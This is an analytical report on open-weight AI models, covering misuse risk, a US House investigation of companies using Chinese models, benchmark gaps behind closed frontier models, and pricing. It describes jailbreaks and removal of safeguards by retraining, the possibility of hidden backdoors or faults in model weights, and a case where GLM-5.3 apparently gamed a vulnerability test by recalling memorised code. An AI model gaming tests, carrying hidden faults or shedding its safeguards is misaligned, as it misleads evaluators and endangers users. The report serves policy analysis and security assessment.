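Hardware is another limit. Few individuals own the dozen data-centre chips needed just to load K3, so most would have to rent the model from a host, which might monitor its customers. An organised group could rent the chips instead. Running costs are a smaller obstacle. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt at one of its simulated attacks cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

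Comparing each release only with the previous one can make a long series look harmless. If every release raised the expected harm by 10%, seven in a row would almost double it. Bengio and colleagues warn about this accumulation. A test on the day of release may also understate the eventual risk, because people keep improving the software that runs a model. AISI thinks its own tests slightly underestimated open models, since it made no special effort to get their best performance. But a given model becomes less dangerous as defenders patch the flaws it can find.

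### How close the danger is

Neither international group sets a threshold for which models are safe to release. Bengio and colleagues accept that the benefits of release may outweigh the risks for models that are not capable enough to be dangerous. They want developers to test, before release, what a model could do if someone retrained it to cause harm. The Singapore Consensus also calls for such tests, but puts more emphasis on coping with misuse that still occurs. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues made societal resilience a separate pillar of safety research because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough.

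Mowshowitz is more pessimistic about safeguards, and headed one passage "Open Weight Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This". Even so, Mowshowitz gave only about a 10% chance that people would regret K3's release, and about a 2% chance that it would prove a serious mistake. Mowshowitz worried more about an open model as capable as Mythos, and expected one within a few months of July 2026. Mowshowitz opposed banning Chinese open models from the United States, but thought the government should consider keeping them out of critical infrastructure.

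Ball was less worried about K3. In a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, Ball called open-weight models "effectively ungovernable" but thought K3 made the world only "a bit more dangerous", and might accept that much marginal risk. Ball later wrote that frontier models were approaching the point where releasing their weights would be too dangerous for national security without a major technical breakthrough in safety.

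Ball's employer competes with open-weight developers, so these judgements should be read with caution. However, Ball had already written in 2024 that frontier AI might one day become too dangerous to release openly. Ball's post also made economic claims, including that open models discourage investment in frontier development. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) disputes these economic claims, but the safety argument does not depend on them.

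### Abuse of closed models

Supporters of release can point out that most users never remove safeguards and that people abuse closed models too. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards. Militants of the Nigerian group Boko Haram have used AI, mostly closed models, to plan attacks, according to New York Times reporting cited in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AISI had found universal jailbreaks, which get round a model's safeguards across a wide range of requests, for every system it had tested by December 2025.

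The behaviour of most users is weak evidence of how much danger a determined few pose. One skilled person can remove an open-weight model's refusals and publish the modified model for people who could not have removed them themselves.

Abuse of closed models is a more serious problem for the argument. Attackers who can jailbreak a closed model do not have to wait for an open one, so defenders may have less time than the capability gap suggests. That makes quick repairs more urgent, but a later open release then adds less risk. Such abuse is also a reason to test closed models as strictly as open ones. According to Semafor, Amodei has written that open models "potentially present a higher risk" but suggested testing all powerful models.

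Closed providers can still respond to jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks once they find them. AISI found that jailbreaking had become harder over the previous two years, but that there had been less progress in protecting open-weight models. If both trends continue, closed models will become harder to abuse, and releasing an equally capable open model will add more risk than it does now.

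## The case that dependence on Chinese developers is the main danger

Two Republican committee chairmen in the US House of Representatives, John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China and Andrew Garbarino of the Committee on Homeland Security, want more American open-weight models but object to Chinese ones. On 20 November 2026 they published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies that build products on Chinese models.

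Their argument rests on a comparison with telephone equipment. In the foreword to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) report, the chairmen recall that another House committee warned about the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE in 2012. Small rural phone companies kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen expect AI models to be harder to trace than radios on a tower, because people can copy, adapt and rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) sums up the strategy as "Give the weights away, sell the stack around it, own the dependency" and also draws the parallel with Huawei.

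The comparison is imperfect because a phone network needs its manufacturer for parts and updates, while downloaded weights keep working whatever happens to the developer. A company that uses an open-weight model depends mainly on the release of the next version and on the work it has already put into adapting the current one.

### From the April letters to the November report

The investigation began on 29 April 2026 with letters to Airbnb, the short-term rental company, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. In the letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee asked the company to list every Chinese model it was using or testing, and to say whether it ran each one itself or accessed it through another provider's service. They also requested any security tests of the weights, internal comparisons with other models, and the amount of customer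 data passed to Chinese models each month. Airbnb had two weeks to reply.

Moolenaar said at the time that the two companies' choices "threaten critical infrastructure Americans use every day", according to Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*. In a letter to the food delivery company DoorDash at the end of July, however, the chairmen accepted that American companies had practical reasons to use these models, including lower costs and less reliance on a few closed suppliers.

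The two committees' press releases quote a sentence from the DoorDash letter differently. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) quotes it as a call for federal policy to "scrutinize" companies' reliance on Chinese models and strengthen American open-weight alternatives. The House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026) quotes it as a call to "reduce" that reliance by strengthening the alternatives.

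The committees worked from the three companies' documents, written answers, briefings and internal model evaluations. They also received classified briefings, held closed meetings with agencies and academics, and consulted frontier developers, some of which compete with the Chinese companies. Evidence from three companies can show why a business picks a Chinese model but not how many businesses do. The committees concluded that Chinese models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track, because a company running its own copy leaves no record on a marketplace such as OpenRouter.

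### Three companies and their reasons

Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer support. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, publicly called Qwen "fast and cheap" in October 2025, and the company told the committees that closed models gave it "limited flexibility" while open-weight ones gave it "full flexibility". But the company also said its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models", according to Reuters reporting that Freedom Bunker (2026) relayed.

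Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that DoorDash told the committees it had authorised and deployed several families of Chinese models. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that uses across the three companies included customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

Anysphere used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as the base for Composer 2, the coding model it sells inside Cursor, and disclosed this only later (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). Customers could not have known at first that this closed American product was built on an open-weight Chinese model. Of the three cases, this one best supports the chairmen's point about renamed models.

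SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 in a deal that valued it at $60 billion. Cursor has since told the committees that it will "explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Cursor did not commit to dropping the models, and the reason it gave was political rather than a fault in Kimi. It may also find Chinese models easier to drop than most companies would, because SpaceX develops the Grok models, which Cursor has helped to train.

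Uren (2026) reports in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, a commentary for the legal and security site Lawfare, that all three companies said they choose models on performance, cost, response speed and flexibility. The committees said American models cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. The difference per task is probably smaller, and Uren notes that the committees did not calculate the cost of self-hosting.

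Price alone would not have been a reason to choose a Chinese model, since OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna is nearly as cheap as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. But a company that wants to retrain a model extensively and run the result itself needs the weights. The committees therefore complain only that the United States has no open-weight model that matches the Chinese ones on both price and performance.

### Which risks follow the weights

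The House Homeland Security Committee's April announcement, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026), covered low-cost, open-weight and remotely accessed Chinese models together, but a company's exposure depends a good deal on how it uses them.

| Risk | Using a Chinese developer's own service | Running the weights on the company's servers |
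|---|---|---|
| Data reaches China | Yes | Not in ordinary use |
| Hidden faults or bias | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of future versions | Yes, and possibly of the current one | Yes, but the current one keeps working |
| Chinese influence over standards | Yes | Yes |

In their letter to Airbnb, the chairmen limit the first risk to companies that use a model through a remote service. The service receives every prompt, and a coding agent's prompts include the source code it is working on. As evidence, the chairmen cite China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires companies to cooperate with state intelligence work, and they argue that a company like Alibaba has no practical way to refuse. They cite no case in which the authorities obtained an American company's prompts. Moolenaar warned in April that Chinese developers could hand over data they collect from Airbnb and Anysphere, but a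 developer collects nothing from a copy that someone else runs. A company that rents the same weights from an American host also keeps its prompts from the developer, though the host sees them.

Hidden faults are different, because they travel with the weights. The letter cites three tests:

- The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that DeepSeek R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks, against 8% for comparable American models.
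- Cisco, the networking company, reported that R1 failed to block a single harmful prompt.
- CrowdStrike, a security company, found that terms the Chinese government considers sensitive made DeepSeek's code significantly more likely to be insecure.

The first two results show that R1 was easy to misuse. That could matter to Airbnb if customers tried to manipulate its support agent, but it is not evidence that anyone hid a fault in the model. CrowdStrike's finding is more relevant to a software company, because a programmer would have no reason to expect a political term to affect code quality. The chairmen attribute the effect to ideological training, which would make it a side effect of censorship rather than deliberate sabotage.

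None of the three tests covered Qwen. The chairmen reason that Qwen must have "identical structural vulnerabilities" because Alibaba is subject to the same censorship rules as DeepSeek. But two companies can follow the same rules with different data and training methods and end up with different faults. Still, China has since 2023 required public AI services to produce output that reflects "socialist core values", and the Select Committee reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's model covertly censored information. Such bias would do more harm in a tool that summarises the news than in one that rebooks a holiday.

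The November report found that Chinese models may behave differently from others in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. Uren calls this finding "a bit handwavy" and replies that security problems may be hard to detect in any AI system, wherever it was made. Uren is right about accidental faults, but the chairmen have a better case on deliberate ones, because a government hostile to the United States has more reason to want a backdoor in American software and more power over the companies that could insert it. This doesn't show that a backdoor exists, and according to Yeni Safak, the committees did not establish that the three companies' use of Chinese models had led to a cyberattack or a leak of sensitive information. Their report has a classified annex, so they may have evidence that outsiders cannot assess.

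Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that companies will "as always, ignore security and safety issues" to save money. But DoorDash told the committees that it treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted. It accepts only secure file formats, which prevent a model file from running its own program when opened. It also checks each file's cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the contents that changes if anyone alters them.

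A hash can confirm that DoorDash has the file the developer published, but it cannot reveal a fault the developer put there, so protection depends mainly on treating the model's output as untrusted. That is easier in customer service, where a company can limit the model to a few permitted actions, than in programming, where a reviewer may mistake a subtle weakness for ordinary code.

### Losing the next version

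The best-supported concern is that companies could lose access to future versions of Chinese models. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released the latest edition of its flagship Qwen series without weights. China's Ministry of Commerce has also drafted an export ban on AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, and the draft could limit the use abroad of models that officials consider "world-leading". The chairmen also point to licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, as Moonshot's does for hosts of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

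If the supply stopped, a company that had built on Qwen could keep using its existing copy while competitors moved to better models. It would eventually have to switch to a new base model and repeat its adaptation and testing. The chairmen say this can take months, which is a real burden but far smaller than the years and billions of dollars it took to remove Huawei's equipment. Models from outside China can also become unavailable, as the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June showed.

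China's influence over standards is the least definite of the four risks. The chairmen quote a directive from the State Council, China's cabinet, to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who described combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". They add that leading Chinese developers are losing a lot of money while receiving support from state funds and subsidised computing. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises Congress on China, describes a cycle that could become self-sustaining, in which low prices and published weights bring in users, wide use helps developers improve the models, and better models attract more users.

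These sources give good evidence of intent and adoption, but less reason to think that adoption brings control. Qwen's permissive licence would let Americans develop the existing weights further without asking Alibaba. A business that runs a private copy contributes little to the loop unless it publishes its changes or reports problems. Chinese developers would gain lasting influence mainly if programmers built so many tools around their models that switching became expensive, or if users of the free weights went on to buy Chinese cloud services, as Sharma expects.

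### What the committees recommend

The report makes 12 recommendations, none of which had become law when it appeared. The most ambitious is a national programme to build American open-weight models. The government would provide computing power and shared testing facilities, and federal agencies would be dependable first customers for the models. Developers would also get "lawful access" to American frontier models for training. Uren thinks the programme is the best idea in the report, but points out that this access could amount to legal distillation and expects OpenAI and Anthropic to lobby against it.

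Other recommendations would make it easier to tell which models a product contains. The committees want a standard for recording a model's origin and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and components inside a system. If Cursor had published such a list with Composer 2, its customers would have known about Kimi from the start. But the list is reliable only if suppliers are honest, and the chairmen stress how easily people can rename a model. According to Reuters, officials at the Treasury and the White House have discussed a related rule that would require companies to disclose their use of Chinese models. The administration has not adopted it.

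The proposed bans are narrower than the chairmen's rhetoric suggests. They cover federal systems, work on federal contracts and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and would stop agencies' cybersecurity grants from paying for Chinese models. Airbnb, for example, could still use Qwen to answer its customers. The committees also want agencies to test Chinese models systematically and an independent board to investigate serious AI-related cyber incidents. They want common standards with allies and tougher action against unauthorised distillation.

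### Supporting open weights while opposing Chinese ones

Much of this programme would please supporters of open models. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) aims to spare American companies a choice between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap Chinese ones. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Even the Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, which opposes restrictions on open models, accepts that concerns about Chinese models in certain infrastructure may be valid, but it warns that these concerns could count against open models in general.

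The chairmen's position is harder to reconcile with the case against releasing powerful weights at all. They warn that Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, has released a model that can build complete cyberattack tools, and that anyone can strip out its safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. An American model of equal ability, released in the same way, would pose the same risks and be just as available to criminals, including those in China. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, tries to address both dependence on Chinese models and the misuse of open weights by urging the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority. An American programme could publish its training data and submit to outside testing, which would reduce the fear of hidden faults. It would reduce misuse only if its models' safeguards survived attempts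 to remove them by retraining.

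## How far open-weight models trail the frontier in coding and cyber work

Supporters of open models, people who fear misuse and the two House chairmen all assume that open-weight models perform nearly as well as frontier models. Most estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models two to seven months behind the best closed ones. In one analysis, the gap was eight to ten months on tests with unpublished questions.

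### Measuring a gap in months

The usual method takes an open-weight model's score on a fixed measure and looks for the first closed model that scored at least as high. The formula, as yaroslavvb (2026) gives it in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, is

gap = D − T,

where D is the date of the open model's release and T is the earliest date on which any closed model had reached the same score.

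*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applied this method to major open-weight releases since 2024, using scores from Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, scores 337. The first closed model to reach that level was Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September 2026. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, so the lag at release was 64 days.

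Moonshot took 64 days to catch up, but by 3 December a user of downloaded weights was 93 days behind the frontier. The lag had grown because no stronger open-weight model had appeared in the 29 days since K3.1 Pro's release.

The lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model comes out, so the average lag over several months tends to be longer than the lag on release day. If K3.1 Pro remained the best open-weight model for 90 days, its lag would rise from 64 to 154 days and average 109.

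Lags at release have varied without a clear trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the frontier, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95. Amazon's Ergo, published on 1 December 2026, was 175 days behind, yet it scored higher than any other American open-weight model. A company that wants an open-weight model but rules out Chinese ones must therefore accept performance about six months behind the frontier instead of about three.

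The result also depends on the release date used for D. Moonshot was already selling access to K3.1 Pro on 23 October, according to Inc. Russia. Counting from then gives a lag of 52 days. That date makes sense for customers who rent the model, but 4 November is more suitable for anyone worried about unmonitored copies. The choice may matter more in future, because the analyst firm RedMonk found that the wait between a model's announcement and the release of its weights has generally lengthened, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*.

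### Why the estimates differ

Other estimates rely on different tests. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index and lists its findings in *Open-weight models*. Mozilla used data from METR, a non-profit that measures the longest tasks a model can complete half the time, with length defined as the time a human would need. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) comes from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, AISI's counterpart. *How far behind are open models?* pools about 110 results from 17 benchmarks.

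| Source | Measure | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 on 3 December |
| Epoch AI | General index | The best available from January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Length of task | Trend across models | 4.4 months |
| CAISI | General tests | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Cyber tests | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
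| AISI | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, for Epoch AI | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | Several | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | Several | 8–10 months |

CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was similar to two earlier closed models, GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in overall ability and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in cyber ability.

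Some of the spread in these estimates comes from timing. Raschka's 64 days is the lag for a strong model on the day its weights came out, whereas Epoch AI averaged the lag over months in which the leading open-weight model was sometimes old. By Epoch AI's measure, open models have fallen slightly further behind since October 2025, when the average lag was three months.

Epoch AI found that open-weight models trail further behind in cyber work than in general ability, while CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2. A sudden advance by closed models may explain the difference. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had recorded. GLM-5.2 matched models from before those jumps, whereas Barry's estimate came in October, six months after them.

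Anthropic puts the newer GLM-5.3 closer to the frontier. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) likens it to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced about five months earlier, because both can build complete exploits without human help. But the two models may not be equally good at this, and Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3.

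According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla calculated that closed models could handle tasks that take human experts 8 to 12 hours. It also calculated that the length of tasks models could handle was doubling every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months.

Such forecasts have a poor record. In June 2026 the hosting company Doubleword fitted a line to the gap on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and predicted that it would reach zero on 3 December 2026 (*Prediction*, 2026). On that day, Raschka found a lag of 93 days on a related index.

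### Official cyber tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

The lower end of AISI's range of four to seven months comes from short tasks and the upper end from a long simulated attack, so the range is not a margin of error.

AISI used 70 short tasks, each testing one or more skills such as cryptography or reverse engineering (working out how a program works without its source code). A technically minded person with little security experience could usually solve 18 of them. The other 52 required increasing levels of experience, and the hardest eight were for experts with more than ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

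GLM-5.2's success rate was close to those of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the most cyber-capable models released four months before it, both on average and at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The token limit does not seem to have determined these results, because AISI found the same matches when it allowed 50 million tokens per task and used its full set of 96 tasks.

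The open-weight models were also much cheaper at their developers' list prices. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

AISI tested the long attack by running each model ten times on The Last Ones, the 32-step simulation of a company network, with up to 100 million tokens per run. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier.

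AISI gives these results less weight because it has few simulations of this kind. It also cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the cyber skill for the next step or because it could not sustain a long plan. Difficulty sustaining a long plan would also affect ordinary programming, since a coding agent on a large project has to work through many dependent steps.

The earlier gap of six to ten months comes from AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The claim that the gap has narrowed is based on comparing that group with just two models from 2026.

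CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers. It agreed with AISI that the model's cyber ability was close to that of Opus 4.6, but newer closed models were already more capable. On 285 difficult puzzles from a security training platform, GLM-5.2 solved 39.3%, Opus 4.8 solved 48.4% and GPT-5.5 solved 70.5%.

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July, before Moonshot published its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, a test built from 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. The model receives a flawed version of the software and the fix for it. Its score is the share of possible milestones it reaches, from triggering the flaw to taking full control. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. GLM-5.2 had scored 21.4% in CAISI's own report two weeks earlier, so differences of a few points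 on this test mean little.

K3 remained far behind the best American models, which took full control in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while K3 never did. On The Last Ones, K3 averaged 17 steps, six more than GLM-5.2 but 11.5 fewer than the best American models. Four publicly released closed models had already finished the whole attack, the best of them in six or seven attempts out of ten, compared with one in ten for K3.

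UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks if someone directed it and gave it initial access. They called their assessment preliminary. They could run only a selection of tests because of how K3 was hosted at the time, and they based their overall cyber rating on ExploitBench alone.

### Coding on public, private and fresh tests

Comparisons of coding ability rely heavily on public benchmarks. Developers can tune models to these tests, and the answers can end up in training data. Private benchmarks are harder to prepare for, so a model that does well only on public ones may be weaker than it looks.

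GLM-5.2 shows how much the choice of test matters. Z.ai placed its ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. A public test of work in a command-line terminal supports this, because GLM-5.2 scored within a point of Opus 4.7 and about four points behind Opus 4.8, as Tom's Hardware reports. But CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another language and hidden checks show whether the new version works. CAISI's scores on PortBench and on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of reported problems in real software projects, were:

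| | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | 41.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 78.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6% | 80.1% |

GPT-5.5 led GLM-5.2 by less than 6 percentage points on the public SWE-Bench Verified and by 36 on the private PortBench. Gaps in percentage points shrink as scores approach 100%, so comparing the odds of success is fairer, as CAISI does on its overall scale. GPT-5.5's odds were 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on SWE-Bench Verified and about 5 times on PortBench. Mythos Preview's advantage over GLM-5.2 also grew, from 2.8 times the odds to 5.6 times. But Opus 4.8's odds were about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both tests.

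These results fit the suspicion that public benchmarks overstate GLM-5.2's ability, but they don't prove it. Rewriting a whole program is different work from fixing a reported problem, and GLM-5.2 may just be worse at it. The gap of eight to ten months in *How far behind are open models?* has a similar weakness. It comes from eight private benchmarks, while the gap of four to six months comes from nine public ones, and the two sets may measure different skills.

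Models can also remember public code that a test reuses. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had used code it reconstructed from memory. Irregular saw the same behaviour in closed models, so memory may inflate scores for both open and closed models without changing the gap between them.

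One way around this problem is to test models on flaws that became public after their training ended. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini tested eight models on 15 recently fixed flaws in Fider, a web application for collecting user feedback. Each model had the same tools and no internet access. The open-weight models found slightly fewer flaws than the best closed ones. However, Fider is a small application, and Hacktron, the company behind the test, sells security reviews and would benefit from cheaper models.

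Developers also choose which results to publish. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that on the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published for Kimi K3, the model beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. The coding results were close. K3 scored 77.8 on ProgramBench, where Fable 5 scored 76.8 and Sol 77.6, but 67.5 on DeepSWE, where Fable 5 scored 70.0 and Sol 73.0. Moonshot said that K3 trailed both models overall. Digital Trends' *New open-weight AI from China is toppling the best of OpenAI* notes that a different model may have answered some of Fable 5's questions.

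Rankings by other organisations varied too. Lambert reported in July that K3 was second on an index from the testing company Vals AI. @IT reported that by September K3 was tenth on a revised version of the index, but third on SWE-Bench Verified. New closed models had come out by then, so the revision may not account for the whole drop.

K3.1 Pro's coding results are good but uneven. In Moonshot's tests it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work in a command-line terminal, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. K3 scored only 13%, according to kv.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro*. On Moonshot's own test of long programming tasks, however, the score rose only from 55.95% to 61.2%, as news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports. The first result suggests a much bigger improvement in everyday work than the second.

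Many customers care less about how far a model trails the frontier than about whether it is good enough for the job. RedMonk uses the Anthropic and OpenAI models of November 2025 as its benchmark for useful coding help, and judges that open-weight models reached a similar level between April and July 2026. A business satisfied with that level no longer has to pay for a closed model, even if closed models have since improved.

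### When months and ability diverge

Open models can fall further behind in ability even as their lag in months shrinks, because the difference in ability also depends on how fast closed models are improving. Epoch AI put the lag at four months in 2026, which corresponded to 8 points on its index, or 2 points a month. If closed models began gaining 4 points a month, open models could cut their lag to three months and still be 12 points behind.

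Raschka's method measures how long ago a closed model first reached an open model's score, so it does not capture how far the best closed model now leads. Claude Fable 5.2 raised the top score on the Progress Index to 368, 31 points above K3.1 Pro, but K3.1 Pro's lag did not change because it depends only on when a closed model first reached 337. Similarly, yaroslavvb found in June that GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind the first closed model to match it, while the best closed model was 9 points ahead of both on the Intelligence Index.

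Gaps measured in points are also hard to compare over time because the tests change. When K3.1 Pro came out in October, it scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, according to the software developer Simon Willison. That was 3 points below Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, which each scored 53. In late November, K3.1 Pro scored 47 and Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

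K3.1 Pro appeared 8 points worse only because Artificial Analysis had changed its method, and the new tests suited Chinese models less well. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put the model only 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models in early December, so even the current figure is in doubt.

Raschka used the Progress Index to avoid such breaks. But a common scale may not suit every period, since a test that separates today's best models may be too hard to rank those of 2023. SemiAnalysis instead divides the history into eras and compares models on the tests that mattered in each one.

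Tom's Hardware also reports a forecast that the gap could grow to nine months if tighter export controls on chips and stronger defences against distillation slow Chinese developers. However, K3.1 Pro trailed the frontier by less time at its release than K3 did.

### Models and users that the estimates leave out

Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, say that Epoch AI's estimate of the lag is probably too low because closed developers do not always release their best models. Anthropic, for example, announced Mythos Preview in April but gave access only to selected defenders. Raschka counts only publicly available models, so Mythos Preview could not be treated as the first to reach any level of performance.

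Developers of open-weight models also hold some models back. Moonshot held back K3.1 Pro for 12 days, and Alibaba has held back its latest flagship. The gap between closed and downloadable models can therefore grow even if Chinese developers are not falling further behind in skill.

Most of the estimates also describe models that need a lot of hardware. In September, Mozilla put the best open-weight model that fits on a single server 10 points below the closed leader on the Intelligence Index. The gap is wider still for people using a single graphics chip, although Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer chips matched frontier performance within a year.

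A lag also doesn't show whether a model is capable enough to do harm. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders face that problem even though better closed models exist.

The published cyber results for K3.1 Pro come from Moonshot, as neither AISI nor CAISI appears to have released a test of it. According to kv.by, Moonshot noticed that further training had made the model better at finding vulnerabilities, and removed cybersecurity data from the training of the version it planned to publish. The original solved 90.5% of an internal test built on recently discovered flaws in the Linux operating system and two programs that run JavaScript, while the version trained without that data solved 81.0%.

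Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of the same test and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 85.7%. All four percentages are consistent with a test of only 21 tasks. If the test was that size, removing the data lowered K3.1 Pro's score by two tasks, and the downloadable version still solved 17, compared with 7 for Kimi K3.

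## How far a lower price increases use

A customer who switches to a cheaper model can spend less on the same work or get more work done for the same money. Which effect is larger depends on price elasticity, the percentage change in use that goes with a one percent change in price. Cheap models mainly save existing users money if elasticity is low, but bring in a lot of new work and possibly new users if it is high.

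### The arithmetic of a price cut

Suppose that elasticity is the same at every price. Each small percentage fall in price then raises use by that percentage times the elasticity, and over a large fall these steps compound. In logarithms,

ln(new use / old use) = −elasticity × ln(new price / old price).

Taking the exponential of both sides gives

new use / old use = (new price / old price)^(−elasticity).

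Spending is price times use, so the ratio of new spending to old is (new price / old price)^(1 − elasticity). After a 90% cut the price ratio is 0.1, with these results:

| Elasticity | Use | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 1.15 times as much | Down 89% |
| 1 | 10 times as much | Unchanged |
| 1.1 | 12.6 times as much | Up 26% |

The increase in the last row is larger than 1.1 times 90%, or 99%, because the effect compounds. A 90% price cut is equivalent to about 22 successive cuts of 10%, and at an elasticity of 1.1 each of them raises use by 12%.

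When elasticity is above one, customers spend more in total after the price falls. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's coal consumption. In AI, it would mean that cheaper models increase the total computing that people pay for.

The formula assumes that customers respond as strongly to the last 10% price cut as to the first. That is doubtful once tokens cost very little, so the table indicates the rough scale of the increase in use rather than forecasting it.

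### Two studies of one marketplace

The elasticities of 0.06 and 1.1 come from two studies of OpenRouter, both published in December 2025. One, *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), was written by a team from OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It plotted each model's total use against the average price customers paid per million tokens after caching discounts. On logarithmic scales, the line through the points was nearly flat. A 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, an elasticity of about 0.06.

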